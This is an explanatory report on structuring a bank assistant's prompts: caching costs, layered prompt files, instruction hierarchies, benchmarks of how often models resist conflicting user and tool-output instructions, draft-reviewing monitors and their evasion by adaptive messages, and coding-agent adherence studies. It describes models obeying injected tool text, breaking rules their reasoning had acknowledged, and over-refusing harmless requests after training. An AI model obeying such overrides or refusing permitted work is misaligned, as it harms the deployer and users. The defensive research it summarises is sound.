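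Developers who use Anthropic's models can mark the point up to which the system should store results, but a badly placed marker can eliminate the saving. If they put the marker after a block that contains the current time, the system stores a new version with every request and never finds a match. All 6,000 tokens then cost 1.25 times the normal price, as much as 7,500 tokens at the normal price, even though the stable text comes first.

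To qualify for caching, a prompt must have at least 512 tokens on Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 on OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6. Because of OpenAI's minimum, a reusable text of 221 tokens or more becomes cheaper over ten requests at the 10% rate if the developer expands it to 1,024, according to OpenAI's documentation.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings on research agents that searched the web to answer difficult questions. Each agent had a 10,000-token system prompt. In the comparison condition, the researchers put a unique identifier at the start of the prompt, which has the same effect as a timestamp on the first line. Moving the identifier to the end of the system prompt cut costs by 81.4% on GPT-5.2, 78.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45.9% on GPT-4o and 41.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models and their prices are now out of date, but the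 experiment isolates the effect of order well because the instructions were the same in both conditions. On GPT-4o, caching only the system prompt made the first token arrive 30.9% sooner than in the comparison condition, while caching the whole conversation made it arrive 8.8% later.

Anthropic's system processes tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the conversation. OpenAI's order is similar but starts with a hidden message of its own. If the system prompt ends with the current time, the instructions before it can be reused, but the model has to process the whole conversation again whenever the time changes. OpenAI therefore suggests moving such details into later messages. Changing a tool definition causes more reprocessing, because tool definitions come before nearly everything else.

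Loading on demand can avoid this problem if the new text goes at the end. When an agent opens a skill file mid-conversation, the text joins the latest messages and everything before it stays the same. OpenAI's tool search also adds newly found tools at the end. But software that inserts different policies into the middle of the system prompt for each request can reuse earlier processing only up to the first policy that differs.

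Developers who keep the stable layer of an OpenAI prompt in the request's separate "instructions" field may now pay more for it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, models from GPT-6.2 onward receive that field after the rest of the input, so its text can't be cached and is billed at full price on every request. Reusable instructions now belong in a developer message at the start of the input.

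Caching gives developers a reason to separate each request's data from the rest of the prompt, but hardly any reason to separate role from task rules. A dispute limit that changes once a month can be cached with the role, because the cache lasts only minutes. If the bank used Claude Opus 5.5 and edited one number in 5,000 cached tokens, storing the new version would cost 2.5 cents, compared with 0.1 cents for reading the old one. OPENDEV likewise marks 19 of its 21 sections as cacheable, including the procedures for Git and error recovery.

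### The bank's prompt, before and after

Here is the bank's prompt as a single block. The software fills in the time.

```
It is 2:14 p.m. You are the support assistant of a retail bank.
Be plain and courteous. If a customer disputes a payment of more
than $500, apologize for the wait and pass the case to a colleague.
Verify the customer's identity before you change anything on an
account. Lost-card reports go to the card team first and to the
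night desk after 8 p.m. For other disputes, find the transaction,
ask the customer what went wrong, then file the claim. The largest
dispute you may settle alone is $500. A conversation is over when
the problem is solved or a colleague has taken it on.
```

The layered version has the same content in four files, plus a few lines that the software adds to each customer's message:

```
IDENTITY.MD (in every request)
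You are the support assistant of a retail bank.
Be plain and courteous.
A conversation is over when the problem is solved or a colleague
has taken it on.

ACCOUNT-RULES.MD (in every request)
Verify the customer's identity before you change anything on an
account.
Before you handle a disputed payment, read disputes.md.
Before you handle a lost card, read lost-cards.md.

DISPUTES.MD (when the agent opens it)
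Find the transaction, ask the customer what went wrong, then file
the claim.
The largest dispute you may settle alone is $500. Pass larger ones
to a colleague and apologize for the wait.

LOST-CARDS.MD (when the agent opens it)
Lost-card reports go to the card team first and to the night desk
after 8 p.m.

ADDED TO EACH CUSTOMER MESSAGE
Local time: 2:14 p.m.
Keep answers under 80 words.
```

The identity check is in a file that every request includes, so it also covers a customer who only wants to change an address. The time has moved from the first line to the end, so it no longer prevents reuse of the rest of the prompt. A prompt this short would need its tool definitions, or more rules, to reach the minimum length for caching. The apology stays with the dispute instructions because it applies only there.

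Now the bank lowers the limit to $300. These are the lines that change:

```
SINGLE BLOCK
If a customer disputes a payment of more than $300, apologize ...
The largest dispute you may settle alone is $300.

LAYERED VERSION, DISPUTES.MD
The largest dispute you may settle alone is $300. Pass larger ones ...
```

In the single-block version, the dollar limit appears twice, several sentences apart. If an editor changes only the second instance, the assistant isn't allowed to settle a $400 dispute alone but has no instruction to pass it on. In the layered version, the limit appears once, in one file, and an editor can change it without opening the text on role and tone.

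Some of that improvement comes from better writing, because an editor could have merged the two sentences about the limit without creating any files. The files only make it easier to notice that both sentences are about the same thing.

The layers also add two ways to fail. If the agent handles a dispute without opening disputes.md, its prompt contains no limit. If a file goes missing, the result depends on how the software handles the error. OPENDEV skips a missing section and starts with a shorter prompt, which is reasonable for formatting notes. At the bank, the same behavior could remove the identity check without anyone noticing, so the bank's software should not start when account-rules.md is missing.

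The limit may also appear outside the prompt, such as in a tool-level check that blocks large claims. The bank could store the limit as a single setting and have its software copy the value into both disputes.md and the check, much as OPENDEV fills in its tool names. The fraud team would then change the setting without editing the prompt files.

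## Do models follow the higher-ranked message when instructions conflict?

Models usually follow the higher-ranked message, but how often they do so varies widely by model and by kind of rule. In the broadest recent test, the best model scored 97.8% and the worst 32.9%.

In a layered prompt, the software puts each layer into a message, and the message's role sets the layer's rank. A bank may keep the assistant's role and tone in one file and its rules for disputes in another. Expecting both files to override the customer's instructions is mostly reasonable, but expecting one file to override the other is usually a mistake, because both tend to be sent in the same message.

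### How models learn the ranking

A model has to learn from examples to prioritize a system prompt over a user's message. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models of the time often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users or web pages. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply this ranking.

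To be useful to customers, who can only write user messages, a model must follow some instructions ranked below the system message. Wallace and colleagues therefore distinguished between aligned and misaligned instructions. An aligned instruction fits the goals and rules in higher-ranked messages, such as a request that a car-sales assistant answer in Spanish. A misaligned instruction conflicts with them or is unrelated, such as a request that the same assistant explain the equations of fluid mechanics.

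To make aligned examples, the researchers had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and break them into pieces: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines. They put the pieces into messages of different rank and trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message. This taught the model to combine compatible instructions from several sources, as the bank's assistant must when a customer's saved setting asks for answers under 80 words.

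For misaligned examples, the target was the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. The researchers used a model to write system messages with rules such as "never give legal advice" and user messages meant to get around them, then trained on answers that kept the rule. Where no useful answer was possible, the target was a refusal. For tasks such as translating or summarizing a text, they treated every instruction inside the text as misaligned, as they did everything on web pages.

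The baseline was a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had the same extra training without the ranking examples. Compared with it, the model trained on the ranking examples improved in robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of conflict left out of the training data. It also refused harmless requests more often in two tests of borderline cases, one of which consisted of innocent questions about the system message.

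Wallace and colleagues also tried describing the ranking in the system message, with a priority number for each source. Training the model to follow the ranking worked much better, although the two together sometimes worked best. So a developer can't create a ranking just by writing that some rules outrank others, but writing it may still help a model that has learned the ranking in training.

### OpenAI's current ranking

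The Model Spec that OpenAI published in October 2025 has more ranks than the original three:

1. **Root:** rules in the Model Spec itself that no message can override
2. **System:** rules that only OpenAI can set, in the Model Spec or in system messages
3. **Developer:** instructions from companies that build on the model, such as the bank
4. **User:** instructions from the people who use the product
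5. **Guideline:** defaults that give way even to an implied wish, as when a request for a realistic pirate voice overrides the default against swearing
6. **No authority:** tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company separated root from system in September 2025. It revised the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026 and listed no change to the ranking either time.

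The model should disregard an instruction if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, if a later message of the same rank replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. An argument in a lower-ranked message shouldn't change how the model interprets a higher-ranked rule, so a customer shouldn't be able to persuade the assistant to reinterpret the dispute limit.

All of this describes intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match the Model Spec.

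### IH-Challenge

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of training tasks for the ranking. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, begin by defining correct behavior. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies. Take the roles in order of rank, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

```
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ    if at least one reply is in both sets
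Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁         otherwise
```

The bank's developer message forbids the assistant from settling disputes above $500. If a customer asks for an answer under 80 words, the assistant should comply, because it can do so without breaking that rule. If the customer asks it to settle a $900 dispute, the request has no effect, because granting it would break the rule.

Each training task consists of a higher-ranked instruction, an empty space for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the reply. A second model fills the space with a message that contradicts the instruction, tries it on the model in training, and revises it based on whether the reply passed the check. The messages get harder as the model in training gets better.

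The higher-ranked instructions are deliberately easy, such as producing valid JSON (a standard data format) or including the word "kiwi", so a failure is probably due to the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. Guo and colleagues graded with code because a model acting as judge makes errors that the model in training can learn to exploit. Some tasks combine two to six of these constraints, and others ask the model to pick an item out of a message and report it in a strict format. Another group uses harmless requests that look forbidden and counts a refusal as a failure, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

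They trained GPT-5 Mini in this way, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Developer over user | 83% | 95% |
| System over user | 84% | 95% |
| System over developer | 86% | 86% |
| Conflicts written by people who adapted to the model's replies | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Harmless requests in the style of the training tasks | 79% | 100% |
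| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for response style, out of 1 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Only the row for developer over user concerns the bank, and the gain there was large. Unsafe replies also fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt included a safety policy, so the model became better at applying a written policy to requests it hadn't seen in training.

The scores in the last two rows got worse. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, while OpenAI's announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions". A bank would probably accept slightly less pleasant answers in return for fewer broken rules, but a company whose product is conversation might not.

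The simple training tasks cover matters such as required words, formats, passwords and the sentiment of a reply. Unlike the bank's identity check, none of the listed types requires actions in a set order. The training carried over to other settings, including instructions hidden in tool outputs, but Guo and colleagues' main results don't include a test of procedures.

### Two sections of one prompt have equal rank

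The formula has one set of acceptable replies per role, so it can't resolve a conflict between two rules in the same message. If two rules in the bank's developer message contradict each other, no reply satisfies both, and the set for that role is empty. Taken literally, the formula then drops the whole developer message, which nobody would want.

The Model Spec's rule for ties also applies at the level of messages, so a later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank. The phrase "a later instruction at the same authority" in one summary sentence could include a later line in the same message, but the detailed rule covers only later messages. For other conflicts, OpenAI wants the model to work out what the higher-ranked instructions and the overall purpose imply.

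A heading such as "Core rules" therefore gives a section no extra rank, and neither does a separate file if the software joins the files into one message. The split creates a priority only if the layers travel in different roles. (A contradiction inside one prompt is a separate problem, which better editing can often solve.)

In the bank's layered prompt, the identity file defines a conversation as over when the problem is solved or a colleague has taken it on. Someone might then add an instruction to the dispute file to end the chat as soon as the assistant has filed the claim. The table shows what should happen in that case under OpenAI's ranking.

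| Where the bank puts the files | If the files contradict each other | If the customer contradicts the dispute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both in one developer message | Rank doesn't settle it | The limit applies |
| Two developer messages, dispute file last | The dispute file applies | The limit applies |
| Identity file in a developer message, dispute file in a user message | The identity file applies | The customer's later message applies |
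| Identity file in a developer message, dispute file opened with a tool | Depends on the authority the developer message gives the file | Depends on the same thing |

No row lets the bank clearly rank its lasting rules above its task rules, and both above the customer's messages. OpenAI gives developers only one rank between its own and the user's.

Two developer messages come closest. The text that should prevail would have to come last, so the bank would have to move the identity file from its usual place at the start. This would add little overhead, because the software can cache both messages. However, the benchmarks discussed below don't test whether models follow the rule that later messages prevail, so the bank would have to test this itself.

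The skill file in the last row reaches the model as tool output. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implied authority if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A dispute procedure that helps the customer would fit that intent, but a limit on what the customer can get might not.

The bank's account rules currently read "Before you handle a disputed payment, read disputes.md." Writing "read disputes.md and follow it" would be safer, because the developer message would then explicitly delegate its authority to the file.

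Developers may eventually get finer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published method had trained more than three or four ranks, and proposes a method for five. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) mentions a benchmark with up to 12 ranks. If suppliers offered developers several ranks, the bank could rank its own layers, which it can't do with OpenAI's current roles.

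### How often models comply

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 2,688 scenarios five times each on 32 model configurations. All three work at HiddenLayer, a security company. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons, so some models appear more than once.

In 499 of the scenarios, a system message conflicts with a user message, and in 1,824, a user's request conflicts with text in a tool output. The other 365 are controls with no conflict. Models succeeded on 96.6% and 98.3% of the controls in the two settings, so inability to do the task explains few of the failures.

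*Control Illusion: The Failure of Instruction Hierarchies in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper (February 2025), examined whether models favor certain kinds of constraint regardless of their rank. According to McCauley and colleagues, it covered only formatting conflicts between system and user messages. It is now mainly of historical interest because the leading models have improved a great deal.

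Average compliance with the higher-ranked message in the new benchmark was 84.6% when a system message conflicted with a lower-ranked user message, and 69.6% when a user message conflicted with a lower-ranked tool message. The table shows the averages for each type of limit, with an example of each from the bank.

| What the limit covers | Example | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|---|
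| Topic and stance | Discuss only the bank's services | 93.8% | Not tested |
| Details of a tool call | File claims only for this customer | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Format | Reply only in English | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Report every fee in the record | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Disclosure | Keep internal notes private | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools to use | Do not use the refund tool | 71.0% | 77.7% |
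| The user's task and its steps | Finish the summary the customer asked for | Not tested | 66.6% |

When user messages conflicted with the system prompt, models kept to its limits on topic and format much better than to its limits on which tools they could use. This is a problem for the bank, which loses more money from a forbidden refund than from an off-topic reply.

Most of the weakness came from broad bans. Models complied with a ban on all tools in 53.2% of cases and with a ban on all tools but one in 70.4%, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one named tool. The bank should therefore name the tool it wants to ban, or not offer it to the model. It can also write the $500 dispute limit as a limit on the amount in a claims call, which is closer to the rules that models followed 91.5% of the time. That failure rate is still high for a rule about money, and only code can guarantee the limit.

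The pattern was different for text in tool outputs. Models were worst at resisting requests to change the reply's format, and they kept the reply in its proper language only 45.9% of the time when tool text asked for another one. They were much better at avoiding harmful actions, such as closing other people's support tickets (94.0%). The format scenarios tested whether the reply adopted the format that the tool text asked for, so they don't show how well an explicit language rule in the system prompt would have held.

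In the scenario closest to a procedural rule, tool text discourages a tool call that the user's task requires. Models made the call anyway in 63.9% of cases.

The averages hide large differences. GPT 5.4, at its medium reasoning setting, had the best overall score and always kept to limits on tool use when users challenged them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in every user-over-tool category, but only 81.6% when the system prompt restricted which tools it could use. Grok 4.20 with reasoning on scored 92.7% for system over user and 61.2% for user over tool. Qwen 3 235B had the lowest overall score and resisted tool text only 5.4% of the time. A bank can't assume that a model that behaves well with customers will also handle documents well.

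The newest models in the test were GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 97.8% and 97.2% overall, and their makers have since released newer ones. The overall score gives each type of limit equal weight, so for a company whose assistant never reads outside documents, only the figures for following system messages over user messages are relevant.

A model can pass many of these tests by refusing to do anything. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 passing replies from the tool scenarios to see how often that happened. The model had fully completed the user's task in 79.0% of them and substantially completed it in another 16.8%.

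### What stricter wording does

McCauley and colleagues wrote many of the system rules at three levels of strictness. Average compliance with the plain version, which only states the rule, was 78.3% when users directly asked the model to break it. Compliance rose to 93.2% with a stricter version, which added that the rule also covers disguised forms of the forbidden content and that the model should ignore attempts to override it. The weakest model, Qwen 3 235B, improved from 33.1% to 70.6%, and GPT 5.4 improved from 98.4% to 100%.

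The strictest version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the average fell to 85.0%. To pass, a reply had to both obey the rule and contain the scripted refusal, which some models didn't produce, so the lower average doesn't mean that models broke the original rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%.

If a lawyer at the bank wants a standard sentence in every refusal, that is a second requirement, and the bank should test it separately from the limit that the sentence protects.

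For tool outputs, the stricter versions added a warning to the system prompt about trusting such text. Average compliance was 63.4% with no warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 with reasoning rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

This kind of warning, like the identity check, belongs in a file that every request includes, because the warning applies whenever the assistant looks something up.

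The user's wording also made a small difference. Compliance averaged 67.7% when the user named the tool to use and 71.6% when the user described the result they wanted. McCauley and colleagues suggest that a stated result gives the model a clearer task to return to after reading the tool's output, but they didn't test that explanation.

### Customers who write in another language

In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) introduce XIH-Bench, a benchmark in which the two conflicting instructions can be in different languages. It has 78,894 test cases in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese, and they ran it on 13 models.

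In some cases, the messages conflict over format, access to protected output, or the task itself (the higher-ranked message has an instruction to translate a passage, the lower-ranked one to answer questions about it). In others, the two messages assign different personas, and a judge model classifies which persona the reply resembles. Persona conflicts are the most direct challenge to a prompt whose stable layer is mostly a role description.

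Moon and colleagues divide a model's score when instructions conflict by its score when they don't, so a result of 80% means the conflict lowered the score by a fifth. The average was 60.9% when the user outranked the tool, 56.1% for system over tool and 45.2% for system over user.

That makes system over user the hardest setting, whereas McCauley and colleagues found it easier than user over tool. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring. Eight of Moon and colleagues' 13 models are also open-weight, several of them small, and these pull the averages down. GPT-5 averaged more than 96% for each language in either position, compared with about 20% for Qwen3-30B. Even the same model can score differently on the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 90% in both halves of IH-Benchmark, but on XIH-Bench it averaged 71.0% with English as the higher-ranked language and less than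 60% with any other.

Higher-ranked instructions were often strongest in English, but lower-ranked instructions were also often hardest to override when they were in English. In the system-over-user setting, the average was 47.6% with an English system prompt and a Spanish user message, 41.6% with both in Spanish, and 41.0% with a Hindi system prompt and an English user message.

Compliance was higher in 12 of the 13 models when the two instructions were in different languages, and the average gain across all 13 was 3.0 percentage points. Moon and colleagues suggest that the contrast helps a model tell the sources apart. A bank with Spanish-speaking customers therefore has a weak reason to keep its rules in English and just ask the model to reply in Spanish, though the choice would hardly matter with a model like GPT-5.

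### Where reasoning models go wrong

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for where a reply went wrong. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. The model may overlook or misstate the relevant instruction, identify both instructions but rank them wrongly, or reach the correct decision in its reasoning and then break the rule in its reply. In one example of the third kind, the model wrote in its reasoning that its answer must not contain a certain code, then included the code in its answer.

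Kariyappa and Suh tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They placed zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the system instruction and the user message that contradicted it. At each conversation length, they tested 541 conflicts over matters such as word counts and bullet points, and 1,860 over safety rules.

Failures generally became more common as the distance grew, especially for the rules about output. The cause also changed. With nothing in between, Qwen mostly ranked the two instructions wrongly, but at greater distances it increasingly overlooked the system instruction. Claude's failures on safety rules were mostly cases in which the reasoning was right and the reply was wrong. (Another model did the sorting, and the written reasoning may not match what actually produced the reply, so these categories are approximate.)

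The clearest result comes from a small experiment with Gemma. The system prompt told it to answer only in English, and the last user message asked for French. Gemma followed the system prompt in 61.7% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. When the researchers asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with a rule, or whether the reply had broken one, it was almost always right. Gemma could still recognize the rule after eight exchanges, but it didn't apply it while answering.

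Kariyappa and Suh used this ability in two kinds of monitor. One checks the incoming message for conflicts while the model starts its reply. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The stronger monitor removed 81–99% of failures on the output rules, depending on the model. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% when the conflicting messages stayed the same and 45% when they were adapted to the monitor. Reviewing drafts adds a step to every reply, including the great majority that have no problems.

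These results support repeating rules during a long session, as the coding agent OPENDEV does in user messages. At the bank, a reminder sent as a user message would rank no higher than the customer's next message, although the original rule in the developer message would still outrank both. The Model Spec lets developers send messages in any order, so the bank could repeat the identity-check rule in a new developer message just before the assistant handles an address change. The rule would then be recent and highly ranked, and the cached text before it would stay usable.

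### Conflicts nobody intended

In nearly all of these tests, the lower-ranked message deliberately contradicts the higher-ranked one. Most of the bank's customers don't intend any conflict. A customer on a trip might ask the bank to send a replacement card to a hotel, without knowing that this involves a change of address and therefore requires an identity check. The request doesn't mention the rule, so the model has to detect the conflict on its own.

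IH-Benchmark comes closest to this with indirect requests, which look ordinary but can't be fulfilled without breaking the system rule. Average compliance with the rule was 83.1%, compared with 85.8% when the user openly asked the model to break it. For most models, making the conflict less obvious made little difference, but compliance for Grok 4.20 with reasoning fell from 96.3% on open requests to 86.3% on indirect ones. The researchers still wrote the indirect requests to provoke a violation, so the average may not match the rate for real customers.

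Long conversations are another gap in the testing. Each IH-Benchmark scenario has a single user message. Kariyappa and Suh's longer conversations contain up to eight exchanges, but these are unrelated chat. In a conversation with a bank, earlier messages often affect which rule applies. For example, a customer may pass the identity check and then hand the phone to a relative, who asks for a change to the account. McCauley and colleagues point out that a fair test of longer interactions would first have to define how authorized instructions change during the interaction and how earlier actions affect later ones.

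The bank can also cause a conflict itself. Suppose it lowers the dispute limit from $500 to $300 but leaves last year's policy in the document store that the assistant searches. If the new limit is in the developer message, it outranks the old document. If it is only in disputes.md, both limits reach the model as tool output, and only the instruction to follow disputes.md gives the new one priority. McCauley and colleagues similarly distinguish text that a tool supplies as information from text that a higher-ranked instruction has authorized. Their benchmark's tool scenarios cover only unauthorized text. Because they don't show how reliably models tell a current skill file from an outdated document, the bank should delete the old policy.

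## Does dividing a prompt into parts improve adherence?

There is no good evidence that dividing a prompt into parts improves adherence. The most relevant experiments found no detectable gain from any arrangement of instruction files, but none compared an undivided prompt with the same text sorted into stable and changing parts.

Splitting a prompt into separate files can't affect the model's behavior if software joins them back into exactly the same text. A split directly affects adherence only if it changes what the model receives: the order of the rules, the amount of text around them, which messages contain them, or whether a rule is included at all. It might also help indirectly if people who work with separate files write fewer contradictions.

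### A test with 1,650 coding sessions

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested several of these possibilities on Claude Code. In each session, the agent received one programming task and a CLAUDE.md file of project instructions. One line in the file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. A script then checked the first line of each function.

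The sessions produced 16,050 functions across two projects and three models. In sessions without an instruction file, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so the agent added it in the other sessions because of the rule.

The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one project, with 50 sessions per condition. McMillan varied four features of the files:

| Feature | Conditions | Share of functions with the comment |
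|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four had a statistically detectable effect, and neither did the three combinations that McMillan tested, such as length with position.

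Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, so McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor for length was 0.096, meaning the data were about ten times as likely if length had no effect as if it had one. For the contradiction, the factor was 0.053, making the data about 19 times as likely if it had no effect. These ratios depend on assumptions about how large an effect might be, but they stayed above four under every assumption tried.

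There is no such support for an effect of position or number of files. The study rules out effects larger than about 6 percentage points, but smaller ones remain possible. Adherence was 6.0 points lower with four files than with one, so if the number of files matters, adding files is more likely to reduce adherence than to improve it.

The conditions with more files also didn't divide the existing instructions. The rule about the comment stayed in the main CLAUDE.md throughout. McMillan added an AGENTS.md file with more information about the project, then two further CLAUDE.md files for particular folders. At the bank, this would be like leaving account-rules.md alone and adding a file about branch opening hours. The result suggests that extra files do little to distract an agent from a rule, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody moves half of the existing rules elsewhere.

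The contradiction was also fairly mild. The second file banned non-documentation comments inside functions, which covers "// @tracked" without naming it. A model may keep following a specific rule when a general one contradicts it, and McMillan acknowledges that a more direct clash might have had an effect.

### Why the comment may not stand for harder rules

The comment suits an experiment because a script can detect it, it applies to every task, and the instruction to add it is unambiguous. But it is unlike many rules that companies care about, because adding it doesn't require the agent to judge whether the rule applies, keep track of what happened earlier, or follow steps in a particular order.

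The bank's identity check requires all three. The assistant has to notice when a request calls for the check, keep track of whether this customer has passed it, and verify the customer before calling the account-change tool. It can fail at any of these steps. A longer prompt or a contradiction might interfere with them even if it doesn't affect the comment. McMillan treats the comment as an easily detectable proxy and leaves open how the results apply to other rules.

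Some rules are harder to follow than others. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on 256 rules drawn from the kinds of instructions that software projects use. Overall adherence ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%. Every model did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, on rules that went against what models tend to do without instructions. Averaged across models, adherence was 82.6% for rules about quantities and 70.9% for rules about output. A language model did most of the grading, and a different one that regraded a small sample agreed with only 62.1% of the verdicts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

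Even for the comment rule, the task affected adherence more than any feature of the files did. In McMillan's main comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 84.4% of functions when it built a button and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. The button needed only one or two functions per session, but an analytics dashboard needed about as many as the sidebar, and Sonnet followed the rule in 71.3% of them.

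Adherence also varied by model and project. With the same file on the same project, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule in 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6. On the larger of the two projects, Sonnet's rate fell to 56.7%. If the bank tests a rule on replacement cards with one model, it can't assume the same rate for disputes or for the next model it adopts.

### Adherence falls during a session

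McMillan's largest effect was one the study hadn't set out to examine. Each additional function in a session multiplied the odds of adherence by 0.944 on average. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so adherence of 70% means odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. Ten functions later, the average trend gives:

```
odds      = 2.33 × 0.944^10 ≈ 1.31
adherence = 1.31 / (1 + 1.31) ≈ 57%
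```

Adherence changed less smoothly in real sessions. For the dashboard, the odds of adherence fell much faster, with each function multiplying them by 0.831. For the sidebar, the factor was 0.955. In a third task, which was to add a login system, adherence dipped and then recovered, with no overall trend.

In about two-thirds of the sessions with an instruction file, the agent left out the comment at least once. The first omission typically came early, at the fourth function. The agent still added the comment to 55.0% of the functions after that, so it hadn't stopped following the rule altogether.

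The type of code also changed as sessions went on, which makes the average harder to interpret. Adherence stayed high in functions for whole pages and layouts, but in functions for smaller dashboard components it fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among functions 16 to 23. McMillan can't say whether the decline comes from distance, the mix of functions, or something else. The analysis wasn't planned in advance, so the finding also needs independent replication.

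It does fit Kariyappa and Suh's results on longer conversations and Bui's reports about long sessions with OPENDEV. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a literature review, also lists studies in which instructions became unstable over several turns. The review cites other papers that favor layered instructions for consistency, but it groups them with instruction hierarchies and explicit priorities, so they aren't evidence for separating role from task.

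A layered prompt might help with this decline if it brings a rule into the conversation shortly before the agent needs it. For example, the dispute limit becomes recent text when the bank's assistant opens disputes.md. McMillan didn't test this, since every condition placed the rule in a file that the agent read at the start. McMillan recommends automatic checks of the finished code and hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in a session and can repeat a rule.

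### Contradictions in three real prompts

Separate files might also improve adherence by making contradictions easier to find. As Tafreshipour and colleagues' data showed, edits to short prompts seldom introduce a visible contradiction, but long prompts with many authors offer more opportunities. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, compared the system prompts of three coding agents with different structures:

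| Agent | Structure | Length | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Single block, with many subsystems in one text | 1,490 lines | General rules clash with rules for particular jobs |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Flat, with few features and no prompts inside the prompt | 298 lines | Loose ends, such as an empty section and confusion between the names of the model and the tool |
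| Gemini CLI (Google) | Modular, assembled from parts by software | 245 lines | Parts that make sense alone don't fit together |

For Claude Code, Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labeled each by its topic and by whether it required, prohibited, advised or informed. Comparing blocks that covered the same ground produced 21 patterns of interference:

- **Direct contradictions (4):** one block requires what another prohibits.
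- **Overlaps (13):** the same rule appears in two or three places with slightly different wording.
- **Unclear priorities (2):** for example, general advice to run steps in parallel sits alongside a fixed sequence for saving code.
- **Hidden dependencies (2):** for example, planning mode restricts the editing tools while a general rule prohibits handling files from the command line.

The overlaps carry the same risk as the repeated $500 limit in the bank's single-block prompt: an editor may change only one copy.

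All four contradictions involved TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to keep a to-do list. A general section contained instructions to use it "VERY frequently" and "ALWAYS", but the instructions for committing code and for opening a pull request (proposing changes to a project) included "NEVER use TodoWrite".

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug and commit the result. The general section requires the agent to keep a list, and it does so while working on the bug. At the commit, that rule still applies because it has no exception, but the commit instructions prohibit the list tool. The agent breaks a rule whether or not it updates the list, and the user sees no error message. Adding "except when committing code or opening a pull request" to the general rule would solve the problem.

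Separating stable text from task text wouldn't have resolved the contradiction. The general rule would probably go in the stable layer and the commit instructions in a task file, so an editor who opened only one of the files wouldn't see the conflict.

### A fault at a join between modules

Gemini CLI's prompt shows what can go wrong between separate parts. One part describes a tool that saves a user's lasting preferences, such as a favorite testing program. Another applies when a conversation gets too long. A model then condenses the history into a summary with fixed fields, and the instructions describe this summary as the agent's only memory from then on. The summary has no field for saved preferences. Both parts may have been written carefully, but nobody specified how preferences should get from the saving tool into the summary.

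Mason concludes that Gemini CLI is bound to lose the preferences when it condenses the history. Mason inferred this from the text without running the program. The preferences would survive if the software also reloaded them from a file. In January 2026, Google fixed an endless loop in the same component but didn't add the missing field.

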